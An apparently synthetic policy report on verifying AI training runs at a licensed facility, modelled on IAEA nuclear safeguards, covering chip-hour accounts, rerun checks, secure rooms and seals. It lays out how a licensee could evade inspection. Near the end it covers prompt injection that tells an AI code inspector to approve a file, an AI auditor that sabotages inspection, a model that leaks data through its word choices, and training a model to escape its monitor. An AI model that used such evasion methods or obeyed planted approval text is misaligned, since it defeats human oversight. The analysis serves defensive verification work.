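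Inspectors also need a common unit when a facility has several kinds of chip. The IAEA uses one for nuclear material, the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one, while uranium enriched to at least 1% counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% counts as four. An AI inspectorate could convert every chip into H100 equivalents, but the conversion rate would depend on the task, because a chip with more memory may perform twice as well on one task and no better on another.

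### Balancing the chip-hours

Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can work out how much computing time was available in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. Companies that rent out computing already bill by the chip-hour, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 monitoring and control methods, rates these billing records as usable now. However, the records do not cover computers that an organisation runs for itself, and a licensed facility would probably run its own. Its inspectors would need their own record of when each chip was working, for example from electricity meters on the servers.

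A chip's speed depends partly on how many bits it uses for each number. The facility's declaration was based on 8-bit numbers and a working speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about half an H100's peak in that format. Suppose that the next month the researchers use 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The peak is then about 10^15 FLOP per second, and the licensee declares 40% utilisation, meaning that its jobs achieve 40% of that peak. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, R-1 would occupy 500 chips for about 17 days.

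| Item, for a 30-day month | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 1,000 chips for 720 hours | 720,000 |
| One server of eight chips under repair for ten days | −1,920 |
| Registered run R-1 | −208,300 |
| Small runs in the log | −240,000 |
| Use of finished models | −160,000 |
| Idle time | −102,580 |
| **Remainder** | **7,200** |

The figures below the capacity line are invented, but they show how much computing a small remainder can represent. Running continuously at the declared speed, the 1,000 chips would do about 10^24 FLOP in the month, the size of the largest run the licence allows. The unexplained 7,200 chip-hours are 1% of the capacity, enough for about 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the licensee has to register a run.

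An honest licensee could easily have a remainder of this size. Jobs crash and restart, chips wait for data, and the clocks in two logging systems are out of sync. The weather also affects the chips' output. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, during which output varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

The idle time in this account matters more than the unexplained remainder. At the same speed, the 102,580 idle chip-hours are enough for 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, fourteen times as much as the remainder. A licensee that wanted to hide a run would do better to report the chips as idle than to leave the time unexplained. Power readings would help inspectors check the idle time, since an idle chip uses much less electricity than one training a model.

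Some of Rokkasho's procedures would transfer easily. The operator has to declare its stock at a fixed cut-off time, which the plant schedules for when most of the material is in tanks that inspectors can measure. An AI account needs a similar rule for runs still going at the end of the month, perhaps using the latest saved copy of the model. The IAEA also avoids showing operators its measurements until they have submitted theirs. If a licensee saw the inspectors' meter readings first, it could write a log to match them.

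Inspectors could close computing accounts more often than plutonium accounts, every day or even every hour, because closing them takes no sampling or chemistry. A run of 10^22 FLOP would occupy the full facility for about seven hours, nearly a third of a day's capacity, which would be conspicuous in a daily account. But spread over a month, the same run would take 1% of each day's capacity and look like ordinary error. In a year the licensee could hide 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP this way, and could use all of it to train one model by saving the weights and resuming training each day.

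### Why hours are not enough

The account could be wrong if the licensee has lied about utilisation, even when its logs agree with the inspectors' meters to the minute and every chip-hour belongs to a declared job.

If the true figure is 50% and the licensee declares 40%, a fully occupied facility would do about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP over the month instead of the declared 1.04 × 10^24. The difference is about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, twenty-five times the unexplained 1%. The declared jobs would finish in four-fifths of the time the licensee claimed for them, and the chips would spend the other fifth on something else, but the remainder in the chip-hour account would still be zero.

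An account that contained only FLOP would be hard to verify. Inspectors can calculate how many operations a declared job needs from the size of the model and the amount of data, but they cannot as easily measure how many operations the chips performed. Chip-hours give them a physical total that does not depend on the licensee's description of its jobs. Inspectors need the efficiency figure to convert between chip-hours and operations.

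Baker and colleagues propose crediting each job only with the hours that an efficient team would have needed:

*chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)*

R-1 needs 3 × 10^23 operations, which take 208,300 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the inspectors assume that a good team would reach 50%, they credit only 166,700, and the licensee has to explain the other 41,600. This prevents the licensee from hiding work by falsely claiming to be inefficient, but it also penalises a licensee that really is inefficient.

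To limit false alarms, Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation at what good engineers achieve in practice and help the licensee to reach it. That could be politically awkward, since the inspectorate might be teaching a rival state's laboratory to train models faster. But the amount anyone could hide or learn is limited, because training runs commonly achieve about 50% already and even a perfect implementation could only double the output. Utilisation varies far more across all types of work, from below 1% to about 90%, so a laboratory that does many short experiments is harder to account for than one that does a few long runs.

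A licensee could mislead inspectors more by misstating the number format than by misstating utilisation. If it declared 16-bit work at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second but ran the job in 8-bit numbers at 10^15, the job would finish in 40% of the declared time. The declaration would need to state the format of each run, and inspectors would need evidence from the run to check the stated format.

Baker and colleagues also consider estimating operations from the electricity the chips use. In principle, inspectors would multiply the power by the chip's operations per unit of energy. But this number changes with the type of arithmetic, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Many training programs also do some calculations twice, because repeating them can be quicker than fetching the stored result. Repeating the whole forward pass, the stage in which the model makes its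 predictions, raises the number of training operations per weight for each token from six to about eight. R-1 would then do 4 × 10^23 operations, of which only 3 × 10^23 were new. A licensee that falsely claimed to repeat the work could use the other 10^23 operations elsewhere. Inspectors could forbid or limit repetition, but this would make training somewhat less efficient.

A licensee with a mixed set of chips can also hide work by misreporting which chips ran which task. In an example from the same paper, one server can do 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, while a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The licensee says that it ran A on the first server and B on the second, and shows inspectors 100 units of each. In fact it ran B on the first and A on the second, completed 200 units of each, and kept half of the results secret. The power readings might be consistent with either account.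 The inspectorate can prevent this by accounting for the servers as if the licensee had given each task to the machine that does it best.

Counting operations on the chip would avoid most of these estimates. H100s already have counters for this, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. New tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread. Once these counters exist, a licensed facility with 1,000 chips could replace its hardware sooner than the whole industry could.

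Nobody has measured how accurate a computing account would be. The IAEA based its table of expected errors on records from operating plants, and no equivalent table exists for AI. If the account's error had a standard deviation of 1% of the month's computing, and inspectors accepted a 5% false alarm rate, they would have about a 26% chance of detecting a hidden run of 10^22 FLOP. They would have a 90% chance only if the run were about 3 × 10^22 FLOP or larger. Trial accounts at a few willing AI companies could replace the assumed 1% with a measured figure.

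### Where computing differs from uranium

A forbidden run that uses 7,200 chip-hours leaves all the chips in place and in the same condition as before, whereas a theft of uranium reduces the stock. Inspectors can therefore find misused computing time only in records made at the time.

Discrepancies in computing time are also harder to resolve than discrepancies in nuclear material. If a nuclear account does not balance, the IAEA can have the operator take stock again, which is slow and expensive but often possible because the material still exists. Inspectors cannot measure in August what the chips were doing in July, so if a meter failed for three days, those days stay unexplained. The IAEA can also take samples from a site to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work, but computation leaves no particles to sample. A hidden training run does produce a set of weights, but the licensee can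 copy them to a small storage device and delete the original.

The best substitute is a set of records that would be hard to falsify together. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, IAEA inspectors copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks and later used them to resolve discrepancies. The charts belonged to the operator, but Ehinger and Johnson thought that falsifying many of them consistently would have taken great effort. Inspectors could use an AI facility's job schedule, storage logs, power readings and network traffic in the same way. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gave the recorded result.

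Algorithmic progress is a more serious difference. The significant quantity of plutonium was 8 kg in both 2001 and 2022. By the MIRI draft's estimate, however, the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so a gap in the account that is harmless today could be enough for a forbidden model a few years from now. The table below shows how soon this could happen for a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today. It also includes a slower and a faster rate because the estimate is uncertain.

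| Computing needed falls each year by a factor of | One month's 1% gap would be enough after | A year of such gaps would be enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |

To keep the same level of protection at a factor of three per year, inspectors would have to reduce their error from 1% to about 0.3% after one year and 0.1% after two. No nuclear inspectorate has had to improve its measurements nearly that fast. The alternatives are to lower the limits regularly or reduce the number of chips.

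The inspectorate would also have to know the current rate, which is difficult when the best methods are secret. Researchers at a licensed facility might find these methods themselves. If they found a tenfold saving in computing and did not report it, the inspectors would go on using a dangerous quantity that was ten times too large.

### The case for counting anyway

Those who favour computing accounts reply that the other things AI development needs are harder to count than chips. Baker and colleagues argue that data and algorithms take up almost no space, and that researchers, electricity and water can all be used for many purposes. High-end AI chips are specialised and usually sit in large buildings that use a great deal of power, so inspectors can keep track of them without examining much unrelated activity. Ansari adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips through export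 controls and licences.

The history of nuclear inspection gives some support to proposals to account for chips and computing time. Baker's earlier study of arms control found no known major failures in the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems, although weaker versions had failed before. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. He estimated that the direct costs of inspection would be similar or lower. He also expected algorithms to improve, and thought a treaty should update its computing thresholds to keep up.

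These arguments are strongest for very large projects. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to find undeclared use of thousands of chips for several months. At the speed in the example, 2,000 chips running for two months would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four hundred times the 10^22 FLOP (1%) left unexplained at the licensed facility. Inspectors can probably detect a gap of that size with fairly rough accounts, but this does not show that they could find 10^22 FLOP among hundreds of legitimate experiments.

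Some critics of nuclear safeguards would respond to such a weakness by closing the plant. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that states should forbid activities such as commercial plutonium separation unless they have highly credible assurances about detecting diversion. An AI treaty could apply the idea less drastically by capping the facility's computing so that the unexplained share doesn't exceed the quantity that matters. If inspectors can explain 99% of the computing, and the quantity that matters is 10^22 FLOP a year, the cap should be 10^24 FLOP a year, which would allow about 80 chips at the speed in the example. R-1 would then take nearly four months. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, the licensee would have to give up two-thirds of its remaining chips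 every year to keep the same margin.

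## Checking what a training run did

The licensee registered R-1 as a model with 10 billion weights, trained on 5 trillion tokens of text, but the computing account cannot show whether the chips trained that model. To find out, inspectors can repeat small parts of the run and check whether their results match the ones the licensee recorded.

### From registration to sign-off

Repeating part of a run proves little if the licensee can alter its records after learning which part the inspectors have chosen. The licensee therefore has to provide a commitment to its records before it learns the choice. It puts each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the inspectors. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The string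 identifies the file without letting the inspectors read it.

Before R-1 starts, the licensee commits to the code, the settings, the initial weights, the training text in the order the model will see it, and the random seeds, which determine every "random" choice the program makes. During the run, the licensee saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the running averages that the training algorithm needs to continue. The licensee can combine the hashes of thousands of checkpoints into one hash and later prove that any single checkpoint belongs to the set.

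If R-1 processes 4 million tokens at each step, it takes 1.25 million steps. A checkpoint every 100 steps divides the run into 12,500 segments. The checkpoint that ends one segment also begins the next, so the licensee cannot invent a convenient starting point for each. The first checkpoint must match the registered initial weights, and the last must match the model that the licensee presents as the result.

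Once the licensee has committed to everything, the two sides draw segment numbers at random. Each side can commit to a secret number before both reveal them, so that neither controls the draw. For each segment drawn, the licensee brings the opening checkpoint, the text and the code into a secured room at the facility. Computers there check the files against their hashes, rerun the 100 steps and compare the result with the closing checkpoint. If every segment matches and reviewers find only approved methods in the code, the inspectors sign off on the run.

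Each segment takes about 17 chip-hours to repeat, but storage is the larger burden. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint takes 120 gigabytes, and 12,500 of them fill 1.5 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would cut this to 150 terabytes, but each check would then take ten times as long.

### Why an honest repeat gives different numbers

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of examples processed together. Two runs of the same code can therefore end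 a training step with slightly different weights even if nobody tampered with either run, and the difference carries into later steps.

Inspectors who compare results from different equipment need a tolerance loose enough for honest licensees to pass, but tight enough that a dishonest licensee can't disguise changes as rounding errors.

In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the developer records the order of the data and saves intermediate states so that a verifier can repeat selected updates. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit applied similar ideas to treaties, proposing that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory so that inspectors could later ask developers to account for them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, published the same year by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, uses a model's tendency to memorize recent examples especially well as evidence that it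 trained on them.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested its own versions of the 2021 and 2023 methods against an attacker who knew the rules. The attacker picked 100 questions that a model only just answered correctly, then slightly altered its training to change those answers while staying within each method's tolerance. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded 86% of the time against the memory test, the same rate as with no test. Proof-of-learning stopped the attack when the verifier checked single steps, but every attack succeeded when the verifier checked segments of 2,000 steps.

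Proof-of-learning was weak because it reduced all the differences between two sets of weights to one overall distance, so a large change to a few weights could go unnoticed among tiny changes to millions. Su and colleagues instead compared gradients, the adjustments training would make to each weight in its next step, and looked at the whole spread of differences. They set the tolerance by running the same honest training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, then tripled it. No targeted attack succeeded against this test. It also caught every case in which the trainer skipped a tenth of the data, reused old gradients, secretly used a less precise number format or altered the input.

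These tests all involved further training of existing models, and most changed about 25 million weights. R-1 would train 10 billion weights from scratch on 500 chips at once. The rate of false alarms would also need to fall. Su and colleagues set a tolerance using one collection of text, and it wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments from another. If that rate held for R-1 and errors were independent, an honest licensee facing 299 checks would have a 96% chance of failing at least one. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a test that rejects only about one honest segment in 5,800. Setting the tolerance on R-1's own data should help, but confirming such a low rate would take many thousands of honest trials.

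The number format also matters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the results of honest runs drift apart in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. When finished models were run, the drift was often about as large as the change an attacker would need to alter an answer. With 32-bit numbers, the drift was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Training was less of a problem because, even in bfloat16, attacks on the weights required changes far larger than the drift.

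The alternative is to eliminate the differences. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft published for comment, argues that a checker can reproduce a result bit for bit. The operator would have to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided work among chips, and the number of examples in each batch. The checker could then imitate the original order of addition, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for running Qwen3-4B but not for training it.

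One reader of the draft replied that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave identically, including closed components from chip makers, and that any update could break it. Cankaya pointed out that much of the software for running models already gives repeatable results, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. A licensed facility could freeze its software for one run more easily than a commercial company could across all its data centres. Until somebody demonstrates exact repetition of a large training run, inspectors would have to accept results that match within a tolerance.

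### How many segments to check

If a share *p* of the segments is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 1% of segments are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 299 checks all miss is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. For R-1, 299 checks would repeat 2.4% of the work and take about 5,000 chip-hours. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the run, so 299 would work as well on a run a hundred times longer if the same share of its segments were false.

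A licensee that cheats in fewer places is much harder to catch, as the table shows for R-1's 12,500 segments.

| False segments | Chance of detection with 299 checks | With 1,000 checks (8% of the run) | With 3,000 checks (24% of the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 8% | 24% |
| 12 | 25% | 63% | 96% |
| 125 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A licensee can cheat with a single false segment. It could train a forbidden model on hidden chips and copy the weights into R-1 between two checkpoints. Every later segment would repeat correctly, because the licensee really did continue training from the substituted weights, and random checks would probably miss the switch. But the computers in the secured room could compare the weights at the start and end of all 12,500 segments, which takes far less computation than repeating them. Inspectors could then always repeat the segments with the largest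 changes. To avoid a large change in any one segment, the licensee would have to spread the substitution over many segments, which would make random checks more likely to find a false one.

Jin and colleagues calculated how much inspectors gain from choosing where to look. In their example, someone has poisoned a tenth of the training data by replacing it with harmful examples. Checking 20% of the recorded blocks at random would detect the poisoning 36% of the time. Checking only 10% of the blocks where data enters the model would detect it 98% of the time. A change to a tenth of the weights at a single step was much harder to find, and checking half of all blocks would detect it only 50% of the time.

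The formula also assumes that the licensee could not predict the draw, that checking a false segment always exposes it, and that the false work appears in the record. The tolerance weakens the second assumption. If checks exposed only half of the false segments they reached, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 299.

### Deterring a licensee that wants to stay hidden

Inspectors may not need a 95% chance of detection. Cankaya's draft borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: someone who will cheat, but only if they expect to get away with it. Cheating is a bad bet for such a person when

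*chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating*

If a licensee would lose twenty times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter it. With fewer checks, the penalty must be heavier. Su and colleagues put figures on this trade-off for a company that trains models for customers and leaves a deposit against cheating. Auditing 1% of a sample job required a deposit of about $2,440, while auditing 10% required about $256.

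Small audits also become more likely to catch cheating the longer it continues. If 1% of the work were false, inspectors who made 50 checks a month would have about a 40% chance of finding false work in any one month and a 99.8% chance over a year. A licensee that needed to cheat only once would face only the 40% chance.

The argument is weakest when the potential gain is very large, because a government that expected a decisive military advantage from one forbidden model might accept almost any penalty. Cankaya also acknowledges that attackers could practise on a copy of the inspection system and then use only the methods that worked.

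Readers of the draft raised two further objections. The first is that if checks often fail for innocent reasons, a cheater can keep its violations small enough to look like innocent failures, and inspectors may get used to dismissing failed checks. The second is that a dangerous AI model might itself misuse the channels it has permission to use. Its computations would match the record, and penalties might not deter it. A laboratory licensed to study dangerous models should expect to face this problem sooner than an ordinary data centre.

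### Recording what enters and leaves

Repeating R-1 tests only the work that the licensee put on record. If the facility ran a second training job alongside R-1, the record of all 12,500 segments could still be true. But the licensee would have to get the results of the second job out of the computer hall. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record everything that crosses the boundary.

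A proposed "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would use network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable. The device would send only hashes of the traffic to the inspectors, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes, have the operator put the matching data into a secured room, and check whether the declared work explains it.

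The operator might suspect that the inspectors' hardware is sending them secrets, and the inspectors might suspect that the operator is tampering with the hashes. The design therefore includes an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre with no electronics, which gives the operator a copy of the light signal going to the inspectors. The operator can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. A second splitter lets the inspectors see whether the operator changed the hashes.

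A cheater could also hide a message in the timing of data packets or in the technical fields at the start of each packet. The gateway would therefore release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides helped to generate.

The largest remaining leak is through the text that AI models write. When checkers tolerate small numerical differences, a cheater can hide information in the model's choice of words, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a busy cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. On the same assumptions, the 1,000 chips of the example facility would need about nine days to leak R-1's weights. This worst case assumes that every chip produces text for outsiders around the clock. A licensed laboratory has no customers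 to serve, so its licence could restrict outgoing text to a small fraction of that.

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, but one of the cables it is meant for carries 100 billion. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would help only if the operator had no other way to communicate with the chips, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power line.

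Training is also harder to monitor with taps than inference. In a data centre that serves customers, the most informative traffic is the text going in and out. Training sends far more data between the chips, most of it gradients and weights. Cankaya's draft suggests either drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster or tapping a random sample of the internal cables. At the example facility, the boundary could enclose the computer hall but not the checkpoint store, so every saved checkpoint would pass through a tap.

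### The secured room

The room where computers repeat segments of R-1 would hold the licensee's code, data and weights, together with equipment that the inspectors control. Cankaya's draft proposes at least three small groups of computers there, one trusted by the licensee, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. None is connected to outside networks. The groups use different hardware and software, so that one flaw does not affect them all. Each group does the same calculation on the same files, and a result leaves the room only if all the groups agree. The result would normally be only a pass, or the hashes of the records that caused concern.

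Inspectors send in their questions through a one-way optical link. The fast AI chips that repeat the training do not have to be trustworthy, because a small, simple computer gives them the starting point but not the result the licensee recorded. A compromised chip therefore cannot copy the expected answer.

The three groups could disagree because of a fault or because someone tampered with one of them. In either case nothing leaves the room, but the failure can still carry information. Inspectors could program their computer to disagree whenever it found a certain secret in the files, which would reveal one bit each time. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to allow before investigating the equipment.

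The room has a precedent in CIVET, an arms control system for checking nuclear warheads. CIVET analyses a warhead's radiation on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives the inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Repeating AI training requires far more complicated equipment. The draft leaves open how to install the room's computers, power them and load their software without giving either side a way to tamper with them.

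### Trusted hardware and mathematical proofs

Two other methods could replace the room. One is trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that runs a program where the machine's owner can't access it and signs a statement of what it ran. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the data or the model.

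Running all of R-1 inside trusted hardware would be too slow. When Jin and colleagues trained a small image model that way, it took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8. Their system, AFTUNE, uses ordinary chips for training and trusted hardware only for later checks. It divides a run by time and by model layer so that each piece fits in the trusted hardware's limited protected memory. For a language model with 14 billion weights, record-keeping made training 11–28% slower, and each check took between 30 seconds and two minutes.

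AFTUNE's records are large because they include the data passing between layers. Training the 14-billion-weight model on 2,048 examples produced at least 179 gigabytes of records. Even if each of R-1's examples were 10,000 tokens long, the run would have 500 million of them, and its records would fill more than 40 petabytes at the same size per example. The checkpoints that Su and colleagues use would suit R-1 better.

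Trusted hardware works only if both sides trust the company that made it. In a draft, Cankaya doubts that rival governments would. They are unlikely to believe that a chip maker could resist a foreign intelligence agency, let alone its own government. Researchers have also hidden sabotage in chips that is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem but take a lot of computing. zkLLM, a proof system that Cankaya cites, needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens once. At that rate, proving only the prediction stage of one R-1 step would take about 436 chip-hours, while repeating the whole step takes ten chip-minutes. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so they must imitate a chip's rounding, which takes still more computing.

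| Method | Measured cost | What inspectors must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating sampled segments (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% more computing with 5% of segments checked | The computers that repeat the work, and the tolerance | Tested on further training of existing models |
| Repeating segments in a room with three sets of computers (Cankaya) | None available | Their own computers and the guarding of the room | Design |
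| Sampled checks in trusted hardware (Jin and colleagues) | 11–28% longer training for a 14-billion-weight model, plus the checks | The hardware's maker | Working prototype |
| Whole run in trusted hardware (Jin and colleagues) | 31 times as long for a small image model | The hardware's maker | Impractical for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | 803 chip-seconds for 2,048 tokens, without training | The mathematics and the software | Works for using a model; training proofs cover only small parts of one |

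For a licensed facility, the most practical combination is to save checkpoints as Su and colleagues do and rerun the sampled segments in a guarded room. Proofs could be useful sooner for checking how the licensee uses finished models than for checking training, because inspectors can sample short individual requests.

### Deciding whether the code uses approved methods

If the repeated segments match, inspectors know that the committed code produced the model. They still have to decide whether the licence allows what the code does. They could begin by comparing the code with a library of approved programs. If R-1 used 20,000 lines of code and 19,500 matched the library exactly, reviewers could concentrate on the other 500 lines, the settings and the data.

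An unfamiliar line of code may be a harmless repair or a new training method. Reviewers could test it by repeating a short segment of the training run with the approved code instead. If the model learned equally well, the change probably made little difference. If it learned much faster with the new code, the licensee would have to explain why. But some methods help only in large runs, so a short test could miss them.

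Scher proposes having AI systems screen all code, experiment logs and research documents at organisations whose work comes close to forbidden research. The systems would report only findings that matter for compliance, such as a new training algorithm, without showing human inspectors the rest of the code. Software companies already use similar tools to find bugs. For inspection, someone would also have to confirm that the licensee submitted all its code for every review, and that the AI systems were competent, could not be tricked and were not trying to sabotage the inspection.

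An AI that inspects code might be easy to trick. A licensee could add a sentence to the code telling any AI that reads it to approve the file, an attack known as prompt injection. Cankaya's draft describes an early AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that used readings such as power use and temperature to judge whether a computer was training a model or running one. Recognising a forbidden idea in unfamiliar code is much harder. Another system in the draft, Agentic Witnessing, lets an AI auditor read private files but give only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. This protects the owner's secrets but gives inspectors little evidence for judging whether the auditor was right.

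The commitments help because inspectors can recheck old records with better tools. A licensee that disguised a forbidden method would have to fool reviewers in 2028 as well as in 2026. This works only if the licensee has to keep the files for that long, and a violation found two years late may no longer be reversible.

For these reasons, AI screening seems best suited to clearing routine code and sending the rest to people. In a month with 250 small runs, human experts could not read all the code, but they could read it for the ten runs that the software flagged as unusual and another ten chosen at random. If they found a forbidden method in the random group, they would know the software was missing things.

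Training data needs its own review, because a hash proves that the licensee used a particular file but not that the file is labelled accurately. If the licence limits AI-written text, Scher suggests using software to detect it. He thinks the 2023 methods for proving which data a model was trained on are not yet ready for use. At a licensed facility, repeating segments of the run would provide much of that proof, because the computers in the room would use the committed text.

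### When training consists mostly of using the model

R-1 learns by predicting text that the licensee fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task, such as writing a program, and another program scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model thus generates its own training material through inference, the same process by which a finished model answers questions.

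Inference can take up most of the chips' time. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, while learning from it takes about six. But chips often work less efficiently when they produce text one token at a time. If they reach 10% of their peak speed when producing text and 40% when learning from it, inference takes up 57% of the chip-hours. If the researchers also discard three of every four attempts, that share rises to 84%.

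A licensee could exploit this by separating the two stages. The example facility's monthly account included 160,000 chip-hours for the use of finished models. Suppose the licensee uses them to have a model solve programming problems and records the work as a test of its abilities. No weights change, so the work counts as permitted use. A week later, a much shorter job trains the model on the best answers. The declaration defines a run as "all training that contributes to one set of weights", which covers the short job but arguably not the 160,000 chip-hours that produced the answers. An AI inspector like Hausenloy and Li's would correctly classify the first stage as running a model but would miss its purpose.

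The licence could close this gap by requiring a source for everything a model learns from. Each piece of training text would have to match either a registered dataset or the logged output of a named model. If it came from a model, the computing used to produce it, including any used on discarded attempts, would count towards the size of the run. Inspectors could then check random pieces of training text against the log.

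Repeating a segment of reinforcement learning means repeating the model's attempts too, and one different word early in an attempt can change the rest of it. Exact repetition is therefore more valuable here than for R-1. Cankaya argues that developers have their own reason to want exact repetition, citing the technical report of the Chinese company DeepSeek: reinforcement learning is more stable when the software gives consistent results.

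In some attempts, the model searches the internet or runs a program, and the same request may get a different response the next day. The licensee would have to save the original responses so that the computers in the secured room could supply them again. Inspectors could then confirm that the model would have acted as recorded after receiving those responses, but not that the responses were genuine.

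The scoring program also has to be part of the commitment, because it determines what the model learns. Suppose the licensee followed R-1 with reinforcement learning and scored the model on whether the monitoring program could detect what the model was concealing. Rewarding detection would teach the model to be easier to monitor. Changing a single sign in the code might be enough to reward escaping detection instead, which would teach the model to hide, and the run could still use the same data, chips and computing time.

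## Power meters, cameras and seals

Rerunning segments of R-1 tests the licensee's own records. Inspectors also need their own evidence of what happened in the computer hall while they were away. Nuclear inspectors get such evidence from equipment they leave on site. They have little choice, because the IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors for field work and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under its safeguards.

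### What nuclear inspectors leave behind

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes two types. A passive seal closes a loop of wire or optical fibre and carries a number and unique markings, so nobody can swap in another one. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and logs every opening and closing, and inspectors can sometimes read it from a distance. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. They also have to examine the container, because someone could cut through the back of a cabinet without touching the seal on its door.

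Cameras cover places that staff use every day, where a seal would be impractical. Other instruments track material that inspectors cannot reach. Canadian-designed CANDU reactors take on new fuel while running, and the used fuel is inaccessible until it arrives in a storage pool. Whitlock describes detectors, developed with Canadian help from the late 1970s, that register fuel leaving the core and count the bundles on their way to the pool.

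The IAEA had an online enrichment monitor at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector beside a pipe can measure how enriched the gas inside is, if the instrument also accounts for the amount of gas. This gives inspectors a continuous record of enrichment instead of occasional samples.

Seals and cameras let inspectors keep relying on a measurement they made earlier by other means. The IAEA calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors weighed a drum of uranium in March and find its seal intact in June, they do not have to weigh it again. A broken seal does not prove theft, so they reweigh the drum to check. Where material would be difficult to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two such devices together.

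At the example facility, inspectors could test all 1,000 chips once and then seal the 125 servers. While the seals stayed intact, inspectors would not need to open a sample of servers on every visit. Repairs would break some seals, so the licence would need a rule about notifying inspectors.

Seals could also settle much of the doubt about idle time. The licensee reported 102,580 idle chip-hours for the month. If it could plan its work so that 17 servers were free all month, inspectors could disconnect those servers from power and seal the connections. The servers' 136 chips would account for 97,920 of the idle chip-hours, leaving 4,660 to check in other ways.

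### Iran's cameras

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the voluntary measures in the 2015 deal, including some of the monitoring. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), a report to the agency's board and the UN Security Council, describes the compromise that followed. The cameras kept running and inspectors serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency hoped to use the recordings to reconstruct what had happened.

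In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj, Iran, damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data, leaving a gap in the record. Iran let inspectors install new cameras there in December, but the International Atomic Energy Agency could not be certain that nobody had made parts in the meantime.

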